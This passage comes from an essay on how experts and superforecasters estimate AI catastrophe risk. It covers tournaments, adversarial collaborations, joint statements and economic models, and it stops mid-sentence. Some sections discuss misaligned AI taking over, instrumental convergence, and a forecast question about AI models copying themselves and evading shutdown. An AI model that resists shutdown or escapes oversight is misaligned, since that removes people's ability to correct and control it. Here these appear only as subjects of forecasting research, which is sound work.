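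A bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate participants, so the long-run questions needed a different reward. Karger explained the solution to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first gave their own probability, which earned no reward. They then predicted separately what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the organisers rewarded the closest predictions. This method, called reciprocal scoring, rests on the idea that if the other group consists of careful people who lean towards the truth, the best way to guess their answer is to work out the truth yourself.

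Karger and others tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. They gave 500 people no incentive, paid 500 for accuracy, and paid 500 for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. But reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that the target group shares. An AI researcher who thinks the risk is 10% but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5% earns the most by answering 0.5%.

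### What the two groups forecast

Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these final medians. The expert figures come from the AI specialists only.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
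| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters' by 2100, and 200 times by 2030. Experts also gave higher figures for other dangers, such as nuclear war causing extinction by 2100, for which the medians were about 0.5% among nuclear experts and 0.07% among superforecasters. However, the two groups gave nearly identical answers of about 0.004% for extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid. Geologists and astronomers can estimate a base rate for asteroids, so everyone started from similar figures, but no comparable record exists for AI.

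Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce good shared forecasts. The experts lowered their estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%, moving slightly away from the experts. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

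Even this limited convergence may not have come from persuasion. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the change would be statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, which they were not. He added that news about AI safety could have reassured the experts. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, though Karger suspects that those who left wouldn't have changed their minds much.

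The two groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. They disagreed much more about economic growth. AI experts gave a 25% chance that annual world growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

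A survey after the tournament supports the view that timing explains only part of the dispute. The organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. So the experts' figure was still six times as high when both groups assumed that the technology existed. (The survey asked about extinction without repeating the tournament's detailed definition, which makes the comparison rough.)

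The remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes powerful. The teams' written reasons, summarised by Hadshar, include many points outside computer science. People who gave low figures argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that millions live in remote places, and that governments would regulate dangerous systems. Those who gave high figures replied that companies would hand control to AI because it was efficient, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of how remote communities survive or how governments respond to threats, so the specialist in the mixed team was often a generalist on these points too.

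There is also some reason to doubt the size of the numbers. The organisers put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, who gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. When the same people were shown the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a later version without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number on offer, perhaps meaning only "very unlikely". Nobody has run this test on the experts or the superforecasters. They have more practice with probabilities, but even a much smaller effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

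Despite their different forecasts, both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

### Why the groups didn't converge

Some participants blame the conditions of the debate. The experts and superforecasters had already been forecasting for months when they met, and nobody required them to post anything in the merged teams. They argued in written comment threads, and one participant later wrote that they had wanted to set up calls instead. Karger accepts much of this criticism. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. He read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent and others childish. But he points out that critics can always say participants should have spent more time. In the institute's 2023 follow-up, which the next section describes, people spent 50 to 100 hours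 on AI risk alone and still barely converged.

The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own estimates of existential risks. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. The objection is reasonable, but the superforecaster had no track record of forecasting extinction to offer instead. In the example of the falling government, each person contributed a number that the other could check, but in the tournament the groups disputed both the base rate and the strength of the new evidence.

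The payments did little to overcome this. Participants could win money by persuading others, but nobody earned anything by improving their own long-run forecast. Rewarding people for predicting the other group's median encourages them to understand their opponents, but not necessarily to agree with them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. This would explain why experienced forecasters were less careful than they are on questions that resolve within a year, although sincere disagreement without decisive evidence would look much the same.

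Reciprocal scores gave only weak evidence about which side to trust. The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risks. In the top fifth, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI experts. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years. Both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well.

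Recruitment may have affected the results before the discussion began. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent over 200 hours working on existential risk. People who have built their work around a danger are unlikely to dismiss it after reading some comments. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who did take part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the true gap between the groups is wider than the measured one.

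Karger also found that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. He thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. A debate only about AI would do little to change such a belief.

### Who counted as an AI expert

Critics have questioned how much the tournament's AI experts knew about AI. The organisers contacted university departments, companies and organisations that work on existential risk, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and received several hundred applications. Two analysts judged each applicant's publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The experts selected included well-published researchers from leading laboratories, but also people with much shorter careers.

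Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this is a very good criticism. The experts were younger than people usually imagine, and the organisers could not say what larger population they represented. He would rather have started from a defined list, as Katja Grace did when she surveyed authors in computer science. But he noted that the tournament's expert forecasts of extinction were roughly in line with earlier expert surveys. He also suspected that some of the most worried specialists stayed away because they preferred to work on reducing the risks.

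The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, suggests that estimates depend a good deal on which experts are asked and how the question is worded. It used the same threshold for catastrophe as the tournament, the death of 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without assuming any particular pace. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants hadn't seen most of the evidence that people now argue about. The institute has since scored the first short-run forecasts, and a later section examines the results.

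### Samotsvety, a small standing team

A small team of skilled forecasters who work together for years is an alternative to recruiting a hundred people for one summer. Samotsvety is one such team and has a strong record in forecasting competitions. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, Samotsvety (2022) published its members' forecasts about AI. Eleven people gave a combined probability of 25% that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human ones, would take over by 2100.

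Samotsvety's 25% is not directly comparable with the tournament's extinction forecasts, because an AI takeover need not kill everyone. The tournament's superforecasters, who also have excellent records, gave extinction a median probability of 0.38%. If every takeover ended in extinction, Samotsvety's figure would be about 66 times theirs. If one in ten did, it would imply a 2.5% risk of extinction, near the AI experts' 3% but still well above the superforecasters' median. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe would come before AI systems capable of planning and strategy, a condition the tournament's question didn't have.

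The individual answers behind the combined figure ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Samotsvety's separate figure for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining was 14%. Those five thought transformative AI slightly more likely to arrive by 2100 than the whole group did, at 86% against 81%, so their lower figure for takeover did not come from doubts that the technology would arrive. Samotsvety did not publish reasons for these forecasts because its members lacked the time.

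A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guesses that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology than the tournament's superforecasters, and concludes that the two groups would probably disagree strongly even on an identical question, though nobody can say by how much. If that is right, forecasters with good short-run records do not reliably give low estimates of AI risk, and a mixed team's forecast could depend heavily on which generalists the organisers invite.

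Later forecasts by the group don't settle the comparison, because Samotsvety (2024) asked about possible precursors of existential disaster, such as a million deaths from AI within ten years. One member gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving in that period. The same member put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it did and 20% if it didn't, which implies

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

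That 40% includes deaths in wars fought with AI, and the members were unsure whether to count such wars under AI or under the separate category for war.

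## The case for having opponents look for tests together

In the 2022 tournament, people argued about their conclusions for months without having to say what would change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted scientists with opposing theories to say this before they collected any data. In what he called an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design a study together and write down what each theory predicts, usually with a neutral arbiter to settle disputes. Kahneman hoped this would replace the usual cycle of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which each side defends data it gathered alone.

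An early example is a dispute in the 1980s between Gary Latham and Miriam Erez over whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. Erez had found that they did, while Latham had found that assigned goals worked about as well. They settled the dispute by designing a series of experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and published the results in 1988. Most of the conflict came from how the experimenters had assigned the goals. Latham's experimenters gave people a reason for the goal, while Erez's just told them what it was.

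Kahneman's own dispute with Ralph Hertwig was less fully resolved. When people read about a woman with a history of activism, many think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if the question was worded unambiguously and asked how many women out of 100 fit each description. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they ran experiments that both men had agreed to, and found the error in some versions where Hertwig had not expected it. The two men still interpreted the results differently in their 2001 paper.

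Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted the people behind these and other projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, and 29 scholars from 13 projects replied. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody reported that the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their beliefs enough. Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, since everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project.

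Sometimes neither side is entirely right. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, tested 6,181 Americans to see whether conservatives, people at both political extremes, or no group in particular are slowest to change their beliefs when given evidence. According to the title of an earlier version of the paper, the answer depends on the question.

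A joint test can also miss the point of the dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which came out of an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that every theory must be able to make a prediction for the test. The search for such a test may lead researchers to something peripheral to all the theories.

Unlike these researchers, people who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 can't run an experiment to find out. They can at most agree on questions that will have answers sooner.

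### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its tournament. It recruited two groups of 11 people who disagreed strongly (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had given extinction from AI by 2100 less than a 1% chance in the tournament, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate.

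The organisers wanted the concerned group to be people who would probably give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of those they chose also had strong public records on short-run forecasts.

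The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year (less than a twentieth of the American economy today).

Over eight weeks, participants debated on an online forum, where moderators intervened if the discussion became combative. Every two weeks, each skeptic also had a video call with a concerned participant. The pair had to summarise each other's views, then suggest possible cruxes, which here were mostly questions that would have answers by 2030. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls. They turned 33 of roughly 250 ideas into questions for quick forecasts, on which people spent about ten minutes each, and four into questions that warranted about an hour each.

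The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |

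By the end, the concerned group's median forecast was still about 170 times the skeptics' median. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but persuasion doesn't seem to be the main reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were taking the risk seriously. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing error.

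Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The two groups might misunderstand each other, expect different things by 2030, disagree about the longer run, or have different worldviews that affect far more than their opinions about AI.

### Did the two groups understand each other?

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues consider their project moderate evidence against this. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every participant spent at least 25 hours on the project.

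In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly said that the skeptics thought killing everyone was very hard, that many things would have to go wrong at once, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The skeptics listed the difficulty of aligning AI with human values and instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek resources and resist shutdown because both help with almost any goal.

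The two sets of lists are similar, but Rosenberg and colleagues judged that themselves. In a stricter test, outsiders would have tried to tell a real skeptic's arguments from a concerned participant's imitation. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics. People can also repeat an argument accurately without having taken it seriously. Still, ignorance of the other side's case seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

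### Measuring how much an answer would tell someone

Another possibility is that the groups expected different things by 2030. If so, they should agree much more once they know what has happened. To compare possible cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called the value of information. It combines how likely the crux is with how much it would change a person's forecast, and it starts from how uncertain the person is now. If p is someone's probability of catastrophe, their uncertainty is

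H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is zero when the person is sure either way and highest at 50%. Let c be the probability that the answer to the crux is yes, and let p₁ and p₀ be the person's probability of catastrophe after a yes and after a no. Then

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)].

The part in brackets is the uncertainty that the person expects to have left after learning the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. A yes would lower her forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the value of information is

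0.2442 − (0.2 × 0.1009 + 0.8 × 0.2642) = 0.0127.

That removes about 5.2% of her uncertainty, whereas knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. One answer might cut her forecast by three quarters, but she expects to remain nearly as uncertain as before because she doesn't expect to get that answer. This roughly matches what the median concerned participant would learn from their own best question. The median skeptic's best question would remove 9.5% of their uncertainty, but the skeptics had far less uncertainty to begin with.

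A question has no value if neither answer would change the forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's data files for the project, a skeptic called Eve gives catastrophe a 3% chance whether or not a cybersecurity breach kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. People argue about these topics constantly, but the participants didn't expect to learn much about existential risk from the answers. Some of the questions may just have been badly worded. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, for example, but at least one participant thought four published demonstrations of it would be too easy to produce.

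Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether its peers would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of existential risk. Trusting peers can be reasonable, because if people whose reasoning you respect all change their minds, they have probably seen something important. But peers' opinions make a poor shared test, because the two groups trust different people.

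### The question that would close the gap most

A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people expect an answer to reduce the disagreement between them. The best crux by this measure was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

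| | Chance of yes | Catastrophe now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If the answer is yes, Yael and Blake would disagree more, because it would alarm Yael much more than Blake. They would disagree less only if the answer is no, mostly because Yael would worry less.

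To weigh the two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives a combined 22.17% chance of a yes. They measure disagreement by asking how much better each person would expect to score by adopting the other's forecast if the other person were right. For two probabilities a and b, the total of these gains is

D = (b − a) × log( [b/(1 − b)] ÷ [a/(1 − a)] ).

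For Blake and Yael, D is 0.4928 now, 0.6961 after a yes and 0.4010 after a no. The expected value after they learn the answer is

0.2217 × 0.6961 + 0.7783 × 0.4010 = 0.4664,

which is about 5.35% lower than now. Taking 5.35% off the gap of 22.7 points gives the 21.48 points that Rosenberg and colleagues report. A plain weighted average of the two gaps in points comes to about 21.7. Either way, one of the best questions that 22 people found in two months would close the gap by only about one percentage point.

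Other questions would widen the gap between the concerned participants and the skeptics. If the alignment researchers did not halve their estimates, a concerned participant called Riley would go from 30% to about 34%. A skeptic called Claire would stay at one in a billion whatever the researchers said. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would not change their forecasts.

A really good crux is easy to imagine. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction from AI and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI sets off extraordinary economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so their disagreement would almost vanish in 2030. The institute's summary of the project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), suggests that people with such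 a crux would already disagree less. That seems too strong, since Alice and Bob can disagree about growth for years.

The participants did make different short-term forecasts. The median chance of a yes on the METR question was 25% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. But they also disagreed about what the answers would mean. The clearest example is a longer-run question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned median was 43% and the skeptic median was 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. So even if economists settled the dispute about growth, most of the disagreement about risk could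 remain.

The low figures have some innocent explanations too. People can learn only a limited amount about events in 2100 from seven years of evidence. A skeptic's low starting forecast also limits how much they can expect it to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts would then be higher than their present one. People may also imagine different versions of the same event. A skeptic who reads that an AI evaded shutdown may picture a system that technically meets the definition in a laboratory test, while a concerned participant pictures one that defies a government.

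### Looking for better questions with conditional trees

The participants considered each crux separately, so nobody knows how they would react if several surprising things happened together. The institute's conditional-trees project deals with this by arranging questions in branches. AI experts help choose the questions and estimate the probabilities, to make the whole tree as informative as possible about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues also considered some of that project's questions as cruxes for their own.

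Suppose an expert building a tree gives catastrophe a 10% chance. She first asks whether testers will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, which she thinks is 25% likely. A yes would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 22%, and a no would lower it to 6%. She then looks for the best next question on each branch.

- After a yes, she asks whether governments will require independent safety tests by 2040. She thinks this is 50% likely, and it would take her forecast to 10% if they do and 34% if they don't.
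- After a no, safety tests hardly matter to her. She asks instead whether AI will do most scientific research by 2040, which she thinks is 20% likely. Her forecast would be 18% if it does and 3% if it doesn't.

The probabilities on each branch have to average back to the number above them, which exposes inconsistent forecasts. The tree also shows that the value of a question can depend on an earlier answer. In a single list of cruxes, the safety-test question might look weak overall even though it matters a great deal on one branch. But trees require more judgments, and the number of branches doubles with each new level. They also don't produce agreement by themselves, because a skeptic could accept every question on this tree and still put a very low probability at the end of every branch.

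### Similar forecasts over a thousand years

The two groups may disagree mainly about the longer run rather than the next few years, but they agreed surprisingly well on how capable AI will be by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would by then outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

One participant suggested a survey about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average life satisfaction below 4 on a ten-point scale, each caused by AI.

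| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of severe harm for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. (The skeptics' other figures add up to more than 30% because medians for separate periods don't have to sum to the median for the whole period.) These numbers suggest that many skeptics are not optimists about AI, and some said even a 1% risk of extinction would be far too high to accept. They expect the danger to arrive later and more gradually than the concerned group does.

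The groups also gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". The skeptics said that people might remain essential for a long tail of important tasks, and that AI would need much better robots to gain control of physical resources. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

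The agreement about severe harm is less impressive than it looks, because two people can both say 30% while fearing completely different things. The two groups were also about as far apart on whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 as they were on the main question, with medians of 12% and 0.02%. The survey does help locate the dispute, which is largely about how fast AI will gain power, whether it will develop goals that lead it to kill everyone, and whether society will react in time.

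### Different ideas of what counts as evidence

The last explanation is that the two groups have different worldviews. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

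One crux was whether by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought about it carefully believed would work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would cut their forecast from 25% to 2%, and the median skeptic would not change theirs. The groups therefore disagreed only about what such a solution would show. But experts chosen by the concerned team would judge whether it had been found, so some skeptics may have distrusted the judges more than the theory.

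It is hard to test whether worldviews cause the disagreement about AI or just accompany it. Someone who is already worried about AI has good reason to find the comparison with extinct mammals persuasive. The institute's summary also mentions possible personality differences, since the skeptics tended to meet deadlines and spend longer on each question. Each group had 11 people, so this is only a suggestion to follow up.

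### Objections to the project

The strict definition of catastrophe is easy to criticize. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the summary that he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and that the focus on extinction was potentially misleading. He also asked whether AI "displaces" humans if people follow the advice of AI systems that really represent their interests.

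Broadening the question partly meets Greenblatt's objection. When participants forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years by 2100, the median was 1% among the skeptics and 32% in the other group. The ratio between the groups falls from 250 to 32, but the gap in percentage points grows. For the wider set of severe harms before 2100, the forecasts were 7.6% and 35%, a ratio of less than five but a gap of 27 points. A broader definition therefore makes the skeptics look less dismissive without removing the disagreement. Neither question covers a future in which AI takes control but most people live comfortably, one of the cases that worried Greenblatt.

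Recruitment is a more serious weakness. The concerned participants came largely through Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community around it, so their views may be more alike than those of worried AI researchers in general. This was a reasonable way to find people who could present the case for concern well, which critics of the tournament had asked for. The skeptics were also unusual, because they had already spent months in a tournament with experts and come out with forecasts below 1%. Participants chosen because they disagree strongly, and on one side because they had already resisted the other's arguments, will probably be hard to persuade. The project can't show how someone whose forecast was 3% or 5% would react to the same discussions.

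The difference in hours between the two groups matters less than it seems to. The skeptics had more to read and extra sessions with experts, while many of the concerned participants already worked on the subject. If more effort led to convergence, the skeptics should have moved most, but their median barely changed. But the concerned participants may have spent too little time on the skeptics' arguments, and nobody gave them a reading list of the best skeptical work to match Karnofsky's essays.

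The institute published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Its full title is more cautious than the 2024 report's, replacing the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration with its "limits".

### The joint statement by two rival teams

A later attempt began with people who had already published opposing accounts of AI's future. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses humans. That month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet.

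Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop that July at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. With the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, they looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what they agreed on, and the two teams edited it until they were satisfied. It appeared in November as Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

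The statement has 11 points. Both teams thought that AI might reach top scores on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still fail to book a flight on an ordinary website in 2029. They thought "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed on several policies, including independent audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers, and keeping current AI systems from controlling critical infrastructure on their own.

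Some of this agreement is easy to reach, because it only requires accepting that something "might" happen. Kapoor and colleagues give few probabilities, so their statement can't show how close the teams are in the way that the 2023 forecasts could. The AI 2027 team also agreed only narrowly about 2029. Their median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

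Kapoor and Narayanan make a more valuable concession when they accept that, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful. Kahneman wanted this sort of commitment. Unfortunately, the result would come too late to help anyone who has to prepare for strong AGI, and the teams said they were still working on measures that could distinguish their two futures earlier.

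Such measures are hard to find because both sides expect similar things over the next few years, so the same events can fit either theory. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a separate reply from the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overcome the obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Kapoor and Narayanan think those obstacles lie outside the laboratory, in the slow process of learning from real use, where better AI design can't remove them. A useful test would have to address that difference directly, for example by measuring whether companies that automate most of their AI research make faster progress.

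AI systems could help find such tests. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, brought AI into a dispute among psychologists, who can at least settle their differences with experiments. In disputes about AI, a language model could suggest thousands of cruxes and check people's probabilities for consistency, work that took the 2023 organisers two months. But the participants in that project already had about 250 ideas to choose from. They lacked questions whose answers both sides would interpret the same way. A skeptic also has little reason to accept an AI system as a neutral judge of how dangerous AI is.

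## The case for one model joining technology, economics and strategy

In the 2023 project, some participants thought that very fast economic growth would make a catastrophe more likely, and others thought it would make one less likely. A probability alone doesn't show the steps behind such a view, so modellers want people to write those steps down. In a joined model, which economists call an integrated assessment model, each discipline writes its part, or module, as equations. Anyone who disagrees with the result then has to identify the equation or number they think is wrong.

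A joined model also stops people from combining assumptions that can't all be true. For example, an economist can't assume modest investment in AI while a computer scientist, working in the same model, assumes chips that only enormous investment would buy.

### What climate models gave to policy

The best-known example is DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that the economist William Nordhaus published in 1992. In DICE, economic output causes carbon dioxide emissions, the emissions raise the temperature, and the warming destroys part of later output. The 2016 version uses the formula

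share of output lost = 0.00236 × (warming in °C)²,

which gives a loss of 2.1% at three degrees and 8.5% at six. An imaginary planner then chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions, so that people are as well off as possible over the long run.

Governments can use such a model to calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2010 the American government ran DICE and two similar models, settled on a central figure of $21, and used it to judge whether regulations were worth their cost. The figure depended heavily on how much weight was given to future damage. It was $5 at a discount rate of 5% a year and $35 at 2.5%.

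Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, attacked these models in a 2013 article, *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* He argued that the results depend most on the functions economists know least about. The damage formula had almost no theory or data behind it, especially for extreme warming, where a catastrophe is most likely. A modeller could get nearly any answer by choosing the inputs, and the equations made that answer look precise. Pindyck later surveyed economists and climate scientists instead of relying on these models.

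Defenders of the models, including John Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, replied in 2017 that a government that regulates emissions has to put some value on the damage, even if it never states that value. Others can criticise and improve written assumptions more easily than a private judgment. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency replaced the climate, damage and discounting parts one by one, and its central estimate rose to $190.

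This is a good defence when there is evidence that can be used to improve a module. Economists have records of how heat affects harvests and deaths, but none of an economy in which machines do most of the work.

### From investment to computing power

The research institute Epoch AI brought the method to AI with *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Its first module turns money into effective compute, the amount of computation available for AI, adjusted upwards for better algorithms:

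effective compute = Q × S.

Q is the number of operations that the world's AI hardware can perform in a year. S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025 and doubles when better algorithms halve the operations needed for the same result. A further term limits Q because computers give off heat, but it matters only at enormous scales. If a dollar buys hardware that performs H operations a year, one effective operation a year costs 1/(H × S) dollars. Epoch AI starts H at about 10¹⁸.

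Better software gets more out of every installed chip, while a better chip design helps only the chips that companies buy afterwards. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, knew of no earlier model that made this distinction and considers it central to the economics of investment.

Research raises both H and S. For hardware,

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ,

where R is yearly spending on hardware research and θ is a scaling constant. λ measures how much extra spending helps, and φ measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Software follows the same equation with its own values. By default λ is 0.14 for both, so doubling the spending speeds up progress by only about 10%. For software φ is 0.32, which means that after a tenfold improvement the same spending produces progress at about half the speed.

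Growth also slows as each efficiency approaches a ceiling. Epoch AI calls the ceiling for software highly speculative, and puts it at a 10,000-fold improvement in one place and a 100,000-fold improvement in another.

Buying hardware quickly costs more, because factories and specialised machines take years to build. With the default settings, expanding the world's stock by 10% in a year costs about a third more than the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. Wear and obsolescence also remove 30% of the stock every year.

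### From computing power to automated work

The second module lines up all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest and calculates the share f that AI can do:

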